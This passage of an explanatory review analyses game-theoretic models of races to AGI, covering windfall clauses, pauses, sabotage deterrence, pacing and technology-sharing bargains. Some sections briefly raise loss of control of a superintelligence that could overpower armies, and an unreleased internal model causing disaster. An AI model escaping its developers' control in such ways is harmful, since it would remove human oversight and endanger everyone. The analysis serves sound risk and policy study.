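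Only the team with the higher coefficient enters. Suppose b is 1 and k is 0.2 for both teams, but a is 0.8 for the stronger team and 0.6 for the weaker one. Their coefficients are then 3 and 2. The stronger team invests 3, wins 60% of the time and just breaks even. The weaker team would lose money on any investment, so it stays out. The result is the same with more teams, unless several tie for the highest coefficient. Naudé and Dimitri conclude that the number of teams racing for AGI is unlikely ever to be very large.

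This conclusion depends on the stronger team being willing to spend all its expected winnings to improve its chance of success. If it wants profit instead, it invests less and leaves room for its rival to compete. In the example, the stronger team would invest only 0.75 and the weaker team 1.25, giving the weaker team a 25% chance of winning and the stronger team 20%. A company that has to satisfy its shareholders may therefore attract competitors that would stay out of a race against a company determined to reach AGI at any price.

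Naudé and Dimitri recommend several policies:

- A tax on AGI, set higher the less friendly the system is to human interests, would reduce the prize. In the example, a tax of 75% would stop even the stronger team from investing.
- Governments could buy AI research themselves, attach conditions to it and encourage teams to work together.
- A second prize for advanced AI that falls short of AGI would lead teams to invest more, which Naudé and Dimitri hope would keep weaker teams out.
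- Changes to patent law could limit what the winner earns from inventions that its AGI makes.

If an unfriendly AGI causes a disaster, the government may no longer be able to collect the tax. To deter anyone, the government would have to judge how friendly a system is before it does damage, and a developer could still move to a country with a lower tax. The second prize is also risky because the extra investment makes AGI more likely.

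The contest model explains who spends resources on racing but, as Bova and colleagues note, it does not deal with safety. A lone developer is safer only if it takes more care when it has no competitors. In Armstrong and colleagues' model it would, because it has nobody to beat.

### Promising to share the prize

A windfall clause changes the prize in another way. It is a promise by an AI company to donate much of any extremely large profits to good causes. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed it in 2020 to spread the benefits of AI. Bova and colleagues added the clause to Armstrong and colleagues' model and found that it could also make the race safer.

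The clause has two main features. The winner gives away a share τ (tau) of the prize, and each company has a donation enmity d, which measures how bad it finds the donation compared with a disaster. At a d of 0, a donated dollar is as good as one it keeps. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 − τd and each loser gets (1 − τ)(1 − e) + τ(1 − d). Since everyone values the donations, losing is less bad than it was. The companies behave as if their enmity had fallen from e to

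e(1 − τ)/(1 − τd).

The table applies this to the earlier example, with two companies, an enmity of 1 and µ at 1.5.

| | No clause | Half donated to causes they like (d = 0.2) | Half donated to causes they dislike (d = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner's payoff without a disaster | 1 | 0.9 | 0.55 |
| Loser's payoff without a disaster | 0 | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| Effective enmity | 1 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| Risk of disaster | 25% | 0% | 17.5% |
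| Average payoff, allowing for disasters | 0.375 | 0.65 | 0.25 |

If the companies like the causes, the clause removes the risk and leaves both better off, so they have good reason to sign. If they dislike the causes, the clause would still reduce the risk a little, but they would refuse to sign. With d at 0.2, two companies must pledge about 30% of the prize to become completely safe, and five must pledge about 75%.

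Companies have more reason to sign when the race is more dangerous, because they gain more by avoiding a disaster. In the two-company example, they would pledge the entire prize if d were at most about 0.63. With five companies, they would do so even if d were 0.94, a value at which they see the donation as barely better than a disaster.

Bova and colleagues are too optimistic that the leader would keep such a promise. They find that companies can often agree on a clause that all of them prefer to having none, even after learning who is ahead, and infer that companies that signed early would not want to leave. But in the paper's main example (two companies, µ = 2 and e = 0.5), the leader turns out to be so far ahead in about 56% of races that it can be completely safe without any clause. It would then gain nothing by giving away money, and would do better to leave. Leaving would not make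 that race less safe, but the good causes would lose their money.

The clause could also fail in other ways. In Bova and colleagues' version, it takes effect only when every competitor has signed, so a single refusal blocks it, and a company founded later might never sign. In the original proposal, O'Keefe and colleagues accept as a valid concern that investors may prefer companies without such an obligation. The promise would also be hardest to enforce when it mattered, because a winner with enormous profits might have the power to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

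Larks (2023), in *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, raises a different objection, that the clause would mainly benefit the companies' managers and concentrate wealth and power in their hands. This matters for the model because Bova and colleagues assume that a donation is worth the same to a company whether it or its rival wins. If the winner's managers decide where the money goes, a company that loses the race also loses that influence. Enmity then falls by less than the formula predicts, and may not fall at all.

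The clause also requires a prize that the winner can give away, so it suits companies racing for profit better than states racing for military superiority.

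## Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

Besides changing the prize, racers could agree to pause. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and the public strongly supports it. Critics replied that a country that stopped would fall behind. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) cite the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which pointed to a plan for superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment, by the head of the Chinese company Alibaba.

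These critics see the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which an agreement to pause would not last. Whether they are right depends on how likely a disaster is and who would suffer from it.

### A constructed example

The numbers in this example are made up to show how the game can change. Two states each choose whether to pause or to race towards superintelligence. If there is no disaster, a state gets:

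- 6 if both pause
- 10 if it races alone and gains a sole lead
- 2 if it pauses alone and falls behind
- 5 if both race and stay level.

A disaster gives both states a payoff of 0. It happens with probability q1 if one state races and q2 if both do, and it cannot happen if both pause. The expected payoff is therefore 10(1 − q1) for a state that races alone, 2(1 − q1) for a state that pauses alone, and 5(1 − q2) for each state if both race.

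| q1 | q2 | Both pause (R) | Race alone (T) | Both race (P) | Pause alone (S) | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 6 | 8 | 3.5 | 1.6 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 50% | 60% | 6 | 5 | 2 | 1 | Stag hunt |
| 20% | 80% | 6 | 8 | 1 | 1.6 | Chicken |
| 50% | 85% | 6 | 5 | 0.75 | 1 | Pausing is always best |

The prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt when a lone racer is dangerous enough. At a q1 of 50%, racing alone is worth 5 and a mutual pause is worth 6, so neither state wants to break the pause. The threshold is 40%, where both are worth 6. But a state that expects its rival to race will still race, because racing is then worth 2 and pausing only 1.

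The prisoner's dilemma becomes chicken when a second racer adds a lot of danger. Leading alone is still tempting, with a payoff of 8, but a state whose rival is already racing now does better to fall behind (1.6) than to race too (1). When q1 is 20%, the game becomes chicken once q2 exceeds 68%.

In the last row, a lone racer is dangerous and a second one makes things much worse, so a state has no reason to start or join a race.

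Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma also depends on whom the disaster hurts, as in the earlier example of two developers. Suppose that each state that races has a 50% chance of causing a disaster, independently of the other. If any disaster ruins both states, the game is a stag hunt. A state's payoff is then 5 if it races alone, 1.25 if both race, and 1 if it pauses alone.

If a disaster ruins only the state that caused it, pausing is always best. A state that pauses while its rival races gets 2 if the rival succeeds and keeps its 6 if the rival fails, an average of 4. If both race, each averages 3.75, even if a state gets the full 10 for a sole lead when it succeeds and its rival fails.

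If a disaster hurts only outsiders, the payoffs stay at 10, 6, 5 and 2, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma no matter how likely the disaster is.

### The case for a prisoner's dilemma

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, uses a model to compare what a country gains by accelerating with what it risks. The model assumes that one of two countries will develop AGI. The first to do so gets A, and the other gets B, the value of adopting the technology later. Each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one, which takes resources away from reducing risks. If only one accelerates, the slower country still has a probability x, less than half, of being first. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents dangers such as misuse, loss of control and war.

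Accelerating against a slower rival raises a country's chance of being first from one half to 1 − x. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and a stag hunt if c is larger. With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.2, the gain from accelerating is 2.4. A cost of 2 produces a prisoner's dilemma, and a cost of 3 produces a stag hunt.

The case for calling the race a prisoner's dilemma is that being first is worth a lot and haste adds only modestly to the danger. Abraham and colleagues list new markets, influence over technical standards and military advantage among the winner's possible gains. If the United States and China both think these gains outweigh the risk, neither will want to slow down alone.

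The paper's title overstates its result, because the model does not establish which side of the inequality is larger. But Abraham and colleagues expect incentives to favour acceleration until governments share an understanding of the risks and have a way to coordinate. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND paper, Root (2026) likewise finds that existential risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

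Abraham and colleagues dismiss chicken as unrealistic, but this depends on their model's premise that the first country to accelerate creates all the danger, an assumption they suggest relaxing. Under this assumption, the second country adds no danger by accelerating, so it always gains from doing so. If the danger instead reduced each side's payoff by 2 when one country accelerated and by 5 when both did, the second would lose 3 and gain only 2.4 by accelerating, and the game would be chicken.

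A more elaborate version includes what countries earn from lesser AI products before AGI arrives. Abraham and colleagues find that a long wait makes restraint easier to sustain, provided that restraint earns more in the meantime. That condition is doubtful, because a product that reaches the market sooner will often earn more. Suppose c is 3, which gave a stag hunt above, and each round has a 10% chance of producing AGI. Countries will then earn money from lesser products for nine rounds on average, and a country that earns just 0.07 more per round by accelerating alone will again be tempted to race.

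### What if states mainly want to survive?

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence between states is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. They start from what advocates of racing themselves assume: superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. If all this is true, they think a state that races faces three dangers:

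- **War.** Rivals would see the project as a threat to their existence and might attack its data centres before it was finished. They might hold off if they did not understand the project, could not detect it or expected to win the race themselves. But a state has little reason to race against rivals who do not understand what is at stake, a project of this size would be hard to hide, and rivals who expect to win must be close behind.
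- **Loss of control.** An AI that could defeat the world's armies would also threaten the state that built it. And for the lead to be decisive, the AI would have to improve faster than rivals could respond, which would leave little time to work out how to control it.
- **Concentration of power.** The few people in control of the system could overpower their own country's institutions. An American project meant to protect democracy might end it.

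In the constructed example, a state that wants only to be safe gains nothing from dominating others, so a sole lead is worth 6 to it instead of 10. Any risk of disaster then makes racing alone worse than a mutual pause.

But some advocates of racing have goals besides safety. Katzke and Futerman quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who called on democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". A government that values superiority for its own sake may still be in a prisoner's dilemma.

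*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, finds that even if states value winning, the race becomes a stag hunt at fairly low levels of risk. In its model, winning is worth W, doom is worth −D, and nobody building superintelligence is worth 0. If its rival has paused, a state does better by pausing too once the probability of doom exceeds W/(W + D). This threshold is 50% if doom is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

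The formula does not include how bad it would be to lose. If the rival is pausing, a state will not fall behind whether it pauses or races, so fear of losing cannot turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. But it can make a mutual pause harder to reach. In the constructed stag hunt, a state should pause if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to pause. If falling behind were worth 0 instead of 2, that threshold would rise to 67%.

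This affects how good inspections need to be. Katzke and Futerman argue that inspections could be far from perfect and still be enough, because a mutual pause is so much better than a race. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. (Their table gives the column player's payoff first. If it were read in the usual order, holding back would always be best.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11% likely to do the same.

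But the illustration treats holding back alone as only slightly worse than a mutual race. If superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage, which is the assumption that makes a race so dangerous, a state that held back alone would be at its rival's mercy. With a payoff of −10 instead of 0 for that outcome, a state would need to be 58% confident, rather than 11%, that its rival would hold back before doing so itself.

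Katzke and Futerman think the necessary confidence is achievable. AI in general is hard to inspect, but a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres that rivals could see, and the rest of the economy would not depend on the project until it succeeded. They acknowledge that inspection would become harder if developers could spread the work over many sites or do it with much less computing power.

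They also give an example in which a state would race despite fearing extinction. The United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States does not, which it considers just as bad as losing control. Racing is then the less dangerous choice. An agreement would change this if it reduced the chance of China going ahead to less than 10%.

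### What moves companies towards cooperation?

Courts, customers and regulators can change the payoffs that companies face. Askell and colleagues identify five factors that make a company more likely to develop AI responsibly when its competitors might not. One is trust that the competitors will cooperate. The other four correspond to the payoffs in the games. Higher R and S give a company more reason to cooperate, as do lower T and P.

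In a prisoner's dilemma, a company does better by racing even if it trusts the other to hold back, but a penalty can change that. Suppose two companies face the payoffs in the first row of the table. A fine of 2.5 on any company that races would reduce T from 8 to 5.5 and P from 3.5 to 1. Holding back would then be the best choice whatever the other company did, so neither would need to trust the other. A bonus of 2.5 from customers who prefer careful companies would have the same effect.

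Askell and colleagues suggest that this is why drug companies, which also gain from reaching the market early, do not routinely race to the bottom on safety. Regulation, liability and market pressure make unsafe drugs costly for the companies that sell them. These pressures are weaker in AI, partly because a disaster could cost more than any company or insurer could pay. If one company made a sudden leap in capability, courts and customers might also respond too late.

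Better information could help even without new penalties. A company that underestimates the danger of its systems sees little reason to be careful, and a cautious competitor that knows this expects it not to show restraint in return. Askell and colleagues therefore recommend correcting mistaken beliefs about AI risks, collaborating on shared research problems, opening development to more oversight and rewarding companies that meet safety standards.

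They also acknowledge that being first may not be much of an advantage. Later entrants can learn from the leader's research and wait until the market and the rules are clearer. Some studies find that these benefits often outweigh those of arriving first. If that is true of AI, T is lower than companies think, and telling them so would do some good.

### When does a moratorium serve a state's own interest?

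Roussel and colleagues calculate how bad a disaster would have to be before two self-interested states would stop racing to superintelligence. Their model has four variables:

- **Δ**, the leader's advantage in capability
- **W**, the winner's advantage, from 0 if losing safely is as good as winning to 1 if the winner takes all
- **C**, the cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence, measured against a safe win worth 1
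- **σ**, the uncertainty about the technology.

In the model, a state that pauses has no chance of causing a catastrophe. A state that races has a 15% chance of causing one if it wins, in which case both states lose C. The 15% is Roussel and colleagues' own judgement, based on surveys of AI researchers.

If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). Racing while the other state pauses improves a state's odds as much as an extra 0.15 of capability would. If the states are equally capable and σ is 0.1, this raises the racer's chance of winning from 50% to 82%.

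Two values of C matter. Above the lower one, a state prefers to pause if its rival pauses. Above the higher one, it prefers to pause even if its rival races. The formulas of Roussel and colleagues give these values for equally capable states:

| Situation | Mutual pause is stable if C exceeds | Each pauses whatever the other does if C exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
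| Smaller winner's advantage (W = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| More uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |

Between the two values in each row, the states are in a stag hunt. In the first row, a catastrophe would have to be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good for a pause to last. It would have to be about nine times as bad for both states to pause without trusting each other.

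A pause becomes easier to sustain if the winner gains less, or if luck matters more to the outcome (a higher σ). When luck matters more, extra speed is less likely to decide the race, so the states have less reason to give up safety for it. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but it is better understood as the importance of luck, because one of the two states always wins in their formulas.

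A clear leader changes the result. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice, with W at 1 and σ at 0.1. Both race if C is below about 1.4. Between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses but the state behind races to catch up, which Roussel and colleagues call Subversion. Above 3.6, both pause, even if they do not trust each other. So with a clear leader, both states are less likely to pause when the danger is moderate, because the weaker state is more desperate, but more likely to pause when it is severe.

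One assumption in the model favours a moratorium, namely that a pause removes all the danger and still leaves one of the states with a safe superintelligence. If a pause only postponed the problem of control, states would have less to gain from it.

Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments are coming to see the danger as greater, which would raise C. They point to opinion polls, open letters by researchers, and the international summits and safety institutes that governments set up from 2023. This is evidence of concern, but C measures how bad a catastrophe would be relative to the value of winning. If governments have also come to expect more from superintelligence, C may not have risen. Roussel and colleagues themselves say that competition still dominates.

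### When governments see the danger differently

Abraham and colleagues and Roussel and colleagues both assume that the two sides agree about the risk. But one government might believe that the payoffs are those in the first row of the constructed example, a prisoner's dilemma, while the other believes they are those in the second, a stag hunt. The first government, which is less worried, races whatever its rival does. The second would keep to a mutual pause, but it knows that its rival would not, so it races too and expects a payoff of 2 instead of 6.

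Evidence of the danger might help these two governments if it convinces the less worried one. Inspections would not help, because the worried one already predicts its rival's behaviour correctly. A government worried enough to believe the last row would pause even if its rival did not, leaving the race to the less worried government.

Leaders may also agree about the risk but give it less weight. Roussel and colleagues note that American presidents face elections every four years, which encourages short-term decisions. If a leader in the constructed stag hunt counted only half the probability of disaster, perhaps because the disaster would probably come after the leader left office, racing alone would seem worth 7.5 and racing level 3.5. The leader would then behave as if in a prisoner's dilemma. A commenter on *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* suggests that leaders might also take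 the risk in the hope that superintelligence would let them live far longer.

Finally, each government may trust its own engineers more than its rival's. Suppose each puts the risk of disaster at 10% if it races alone, 50% if only its rival races, and 30% if both race. Racing alone is then worth 9 to each government, racing together 3.5, and pausing while the rival races 1. Both therefore see a prisoner's dilemma, even though each thinks the other's project is extremely dangerous. More evidence that superintelligence is hard to control might not change this, because each government could take it as evidence about its rival's project rather than its own.

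### Can the threat of sabotage keep rivals from racing?

To restrain a state that would otherwise race, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose that its rivals threaten to sabotage any aggressive attempt to dominate through AI, for instance with cyberattacks on its data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear strategy's mutual assured destruction. As AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy* explains, rivals have a motive to intervene whether or not the state would keep control of its superintelligence, because both outcomes would endanger them.

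In the games, the threat of sabotage makes racing alone less attractive. Suppose that, in the prisoner's dilemma in the first row of the table, sabotage has a 60% chance of stopping a lone racer. If it succeeds, both states get the payoff from a mutual pause, except that the racer has wasted 2 on its project. The expected payoff from racing alone is therefore 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 4 = 5.6, less than the 6 from a mutual pause. The expected payoff from pausing alone rises from 1.6 to about 4.2, more than the 3.5 a state gets when both race. Pausing is now the best choice whatever the rival does.

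However, sabotage could start a war. If there is a 20% chance of a war that leaves both states with 0, racing alone is worth 4.5 and pausing alone 3.4. The game is then a stag hunt, because a state that expects its rival to race does slightly better by racing too. A state that had paused would still carry out its threat, since 3.4 is better than the 1.6 it would get by doing nothing, and it would do so even at a 60% risk of war. The threat is therefore believable, but a government that makes it may be willing to risk a terrible war.

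In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) respond to several critics of the proposal. Iskander Rehman and colleagues objected that a state loses its AI programme whether it stops voluntarily or is attacked, so the threat may not deter it. The example supports this objection. If the racer wastes nothing on its project, racing alone is worth 6.8, so a state might as well try.

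Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a determined racer would also have to spend heavily on protecting its project and would face increasingly severe attacks. These burdens would help if they were large enough. They also argue that the threat of attack could still deter a state from using the riskiest methods, especially fully automated AI research, in which AI systems design their successors without human involvement.

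David Abecassis, another critic, doubts that rivals would have time to act, because automated research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months or years, and that governments could agree on an earlier point at which to intervene. This matters because, in the example, the threat works only if sabotage succeeds more than half the time.

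Rehman and colleagues also worry that a government with poor intelligence might attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja consider this a danger of any race to superintelligence, whether or not anyone adopts their policy. They are partly right, since *The Manhattan Trap* predicts similar attacks even without the policy. But a government that has prepared an attack and promised to carry it out might act on a false alarm that it would otherwise have ignored. Hendrycks and Khoja would reduce this danger through inspections, continuing talks and gradual escalation. Rivals would have to negotiate many of these measures, and Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat of sabotage to give them a reason to do so.

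## Can rivals slow down together without an agreement?

A company can respond to a rival that races by sabotaging it or, less drastically, by racing too. If each company can see the other speed up and respond in time, neither gains much by breaking a pause, so both might hold back without a treaty or regulator. Models in which each company chooses only once, such as Armstrong and colleagues', leave out this possibility.

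### What patent races leave out

Economists first modelled races over time to study patents. In Glenn Loury's 1979 model, each firm decides only once how much to invest in research. In later models by Drew Fudenberg and three co-authors (1983) and by Christopher Harris and John Vickers (1987), firms watch each other's progress and respond to it. A firm that falls too far behind may give up, which lets the leader slow down. If the firm behind could still overtake the leader, both have reason to keep going.

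Rivals in a patent race can therefore slow down without an agreement, but often only because one of them has lost. Uncertainty can also slow them down. In a 2002 model, the economist Helen Weeds found that two firms may both delay a risky investment. She compared them to marathon runners who pace one another before the final sprint.

None of these models includes a disaster that would hurt both firms. Stafford and colleagues point out that the main loss in much of the patent literature is the money losing firms waste on research. The risk of a shared disaster gives even equally matched firms a reason to slow down.

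### A race against a safety threshold

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) add such a disaster to a race between two profit-maximising firms. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability grows at that speed. Firms can change speed at any time, whereas in their *Racing to Ruin* a firm that stops cannot start again.

Meanwhile, safety research and public institutions advance at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1. Their progress sets a threshold for how much capability is safe. There is no danger while the leading firm is at or below the threshold. Once it passes it, both firms face a hazard, which is the chance per unit of time of a disaster that permanently ends their profits. The hazard may grow as the leading firm moves further above the threshold, and it continues during a pause because the firms keep using the systems they have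 already built.

Each unit of a firm's own capability raises its profit by α, and each unit of its rival's capability lowers that profit by β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together.

Fudenberg and Koh concentrate on two strategies. Under the **racing** strategy, a firm always moves at full speed. Under the **pacing** strategy, firms that are level race up to the threshold and then advance only as fast as safety does. If they are already a little beyond the threshold, they pause until safety catches up. A firm that is behind races to draw level, and the leader decides when to slow down so that it can.

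### When does pacing pay more than racing?

Suppose the two firms are level and exactly at the threshold, and the hazard beyond it is a constant h. If both pace, their profits grow at a rate of g(α − β) with no risk. At a discount rate of r, each firm's future profits are then worth

1/(r − g(α − β))

times its current yearly profit. If both race, profits grow faster, at a rate of α − β, but a disaster might end them. A hazard of h reduces the value of future profits just as adding h to the discount rate would, so racing is worth

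1/(r + h − (α − β)).

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing if

h ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the growth that the firms give up by pacing. With g = 0.5, α = 0.3 and β = 0.2, profits grow by 10% a year if both firms race and 5% if both pace. Pacing is therefore worthwhile if the hazard is at least 0.05, or 5% a year. If the hazard varies, the same condition applies to what Fudenberg and Koh call the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value.

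But this condition only compares both firms pacing with both racing. It doesn't show that either firm would keep pacing, because a firm might do even better by racing while its rival paces.

Suppose the hazard is 10% a year and the discount rate is 20%. Pacing together is worth 6.7 times current profit, and racing together is worth 5 times. If a firm could race while its rival paced forever, it would get 10 times current profit and the rival 2.9 times. If the firms choose once and for all, this is a prisoner's dilemma.

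A quick response removes the temptation to race. If the rival starts racing as soon as the firm does, the firm's payoff falls from 6.7 to 5 instead of rising to 10. The rival doesn't need to threaten this, because under the pacing strategy any firm that falls behind tries to catch up.

### Low, intermediate and high hazard

Pacing may still fail, because a firm that expects its rival to race regardless has less reason to slow down. A firm that slows from full speed to the speed of safety loses (1 − g)α of growth, which is 15 percentage points in the example. If its rival slows too, the firm regains 10 of those points because the rival's progress reduces its profits more slowly, leaving a net loss of 5 points.

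These two costs separate Fudenberg and Koh's three regions. The table gives the payoffs at four levels of hazard, as multiples of current yearly profit.

| Hazard beyond the threshold | Both pace | Both race | Race while the rival never responds | Which strategies are equilibria? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% a year | 6.7 | 7.1 | 25 | Racing only |
| 6% a year | 6.7 | 6.3 | 16.7 | Racing and pacing |
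| 10% a year | 6.7 | 5.0 | 10 | Racing and pacing |
| 20% a year | 6.7 | 3.3 | 5 | Pacing only |

Below 5%, both firms prefer racing together to pacing together, so the game between them is deadlock. The firms in the model care about a disaster only because it would end their profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm to society.

Between 5% and 15%, each firm does better by pacing if its rival will pace too, but racing is the best response to a rival that always races. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, which uses different numbers, a firm that is slightly ahead slows down against such a rival. It gains a short period of safety but loses its lead, and its payoff is 0.3396 instead of the 0.3448 it would get by racing at once.

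The firms therefore need to expect restraint from each other, as in a stag hunt. The model does not include a source for that expectation. Public statements such as Dario Amodei's call in September 2026 to pace the frontier might help create it.

Above 15%, a firm that is ahead would slow down even if its rival kept racing, because avoiding the danger for a while is worth more than the lost growth. Racing from every position is then no longer an equilibrium. This result depends on the firm being ahead, because if two firms are exactly level and one slows down alone, the other takes the lead and creates the same danger.

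### What makes pacing easier or harder?

Faster progress on safety favours pacing because the firms have to give up less growth. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example, the boundaries fall from 5% and 15% to 2% and 6%, so a hazard of 10% now rules out the racing strategy. But when the hazard starts at zero and grows steadily with the distance from the threshold, faster progress on safety also makes racing less dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing can then remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as capability.

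Patience also helps if the hazard grows over time, since a patient firm gives more weight to the danger it would face later in the race.

Starting late makes pacing harder. With a hazard of 10%, two firms that are level and beyond the threshold will pause only if safety can catch up within about 2.3 years. If it would take longer, they race for ever, because the growth they would give up and the danger they would face while waiting outweigh the benefit of reaching safety. Companies that wait for clear proof of danger before slowing down may therefore no longer want to slow down once they have it.

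Firms can also cooperate in ways that are good for them but not for safety. Fudenberg and Koh show that if firms are patient enough, both can earn more by taking turns to develop beyond the threshold than by pacing. The proof that racing is the only possible outcome, even when firms can respond to all past events, requires firms to be very impatient when hazards are low. In the example, the discount rate and the hazard would have to add up to more than 130% a year.

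The most doubtful assumption is that safety advances at a fixed speed whatever the firms do. If safety researchers need the newest models to make progress, a pause slows them too. And if safety depends on what the firms spend on it, each has a reason to leave the spending to the other. The model also assumes that both firms know where the threshold is. If they disagree about this, each could believe that it is pacing while the other is racing.

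### What if a company can hide its progress?

An AI company's internal models are often ahead of the ones it has released, so a rival may not notice for some time that the company has sped up. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed delay before deployment, during which a new model earns nothing, creates no danger and is invisible to the rival.

A company that breaks the pace can then race for the whole delay before its rival responds, and it keeps the lead it gained because both companies move at full speed from that point on. With a discount rate of 20%, pacing survives a delay of up to about four years if the hazard is 10%, but only about eight months if it is 6%. It survives any delay if the hazard is 15% or more, and no delay if it is below 5%.

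These limits depend on invented growth and discount rates, so they do not show how much secrecy real companies could keep and still slow down together. More generally, secrecy does the most damage when pacing is only slightly better than racing. Even high danger does not guarantee restraint, because both firms racing is always a possible equilibrium when capabilities are hidden.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay, and they mention METR, an organisation that tests the capabilities of AI models. They assume that hidden models are harmless. Racing in secret would be less attractive to a company if an internal model could itself cause a disaster, and more attractive if the model could speed up the company's own research.

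### Can a leader reward a rival for holding back?

Pacing lets the follower catch up, which a state with a clear lead may refuse to accept. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, studies a bargain in which the leader keeps its lead but shares some of its technology. The draft is named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they are not building weapons.

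In the model, two states can each do research. A discovery brings immediate benefits and might turn out to be transformative AI, which ends the race. Research can also cause accidents that hurt both states. Under the bargain, only the leader does research. Whenever it makes a discovery, it gives the other state an older discovery, so its lead stays the same. If either state breaks the bargain, both go back to acting in their own interest, which usually means racing.

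The leader gains because it is certain to reach transformative AI first. The trailing state gets useful technology without paying for research. The bargain also reduces accidents, because only one state is experimenting and it shares only what it has already tested. But the leader still builds transformative AI, so the bargain makes the race less dangerous without stopping it.

The bargain works only if the gap between the states is neither too small nor too large, which Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect. In one numerical example, the weaker state must be exactly two discoveries behind. If it is one behind, it would rather try to overtake the leader. If it is three or more behind, the leader fears a race too little to keep sharing.

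The effect appears when ordinary AI advances are valuable enough for a state to keep researching however far behind it is. If they are worth less, a state that is far enough behind drops out of its own accord, as in a patent race.

Higher stakes can make the bargain easier. When Stafford and Trager reduce the harm from losing from 4 to 1 per period in their example, the bargain fails at every distance. The weaker state would now accept it at any distance, but the leader no longer fears defeat enough to offer it. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, making defeat worse can only increase the danger, because the teams cannot respond to the fear of losing by cooperating.

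Paying the weaker state in money instead of technology often fails. A state that takes the money and stops researching falls further behind, until the leader has no reason to keep paying. The weaker state can foresee this, so it would start racing shortly before the payments stopped. The leader, expecting that, would stop paying even earlier. If both reason this way back to the beginning, they never make a deal. A single large payment is no better, because the weaker state could take it and race anyway. Shared technology keeps the weaker state close enough to be a threat, which gives the leader a reason to keep its word.

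The main historical evidence is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The United States and the Soviet Union originally negotiated a ban on spreading nuclear weapons. Countries without such weapons objected that they would be giving something up and getting nothing in return, and the final text included a promise of access to civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them.

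It is hard to tell how much of this restraint the bargain explains, partly because many countries also rely on a nuclear-armed ally for protection. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that one historian, Dane Swango, rejects the view that the treaty was a trade of this kind, and that some studies find countries more likely to seek nuclear weapons after receiving help with civilian nuclear technology. This last finding is a particular worry for AI, because the technology a leader shared might be useful in the race that sharing was meant to prevent.

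### What if waiting makes the technology safer?

A racer may also wait out of self-interest, to learn how to use a technology before deploying it. This is the main reason for restraint in Stafford and colleagues' model, where two states gradually learn about a technology that could give one of them a decisive advantage. At each step, a state can deploy the most powerful version it can build, deploy a weaker one it understands better, or wait. Deploying a more powerful version makes the state more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster for both. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can win safely.

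States face similar choices about existing weapons. President Eisenhower allowed American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded. This made a fast response more likely, but he knew it also made an unintended nuclear war more likely.

A state that is behind may deploy its technology now rather than wait. Suppose it has a 10% chance of winning if it waits, and its rival otherwise wins safely. If it deploys now, it has a 40% chance of winning and a 20% chance of causing a disaster, and otherwise loses. In the model, a win is worth 0, a disaster −1 and a defeat −e, where e is enmity. The state waits if its enmity is below 0.4 and deploys now if it is higher. If its technology were so weak that deploying it gave only a 10% chance of winning, it would always wait, because enmity in the model is always below 1.

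A racer is therefore dangerous when it hates losing and is close enough to have a chance of winning. Catching up can reduce the danger, because the racer can then get the same performance with less risk. Stafford and colleagues note that other countries could reduce the danger by helping such a state catch up or by helping the leader pull further ahead. They caution against treating this as a general policy, and reducing the enmity between the rivals may be better.

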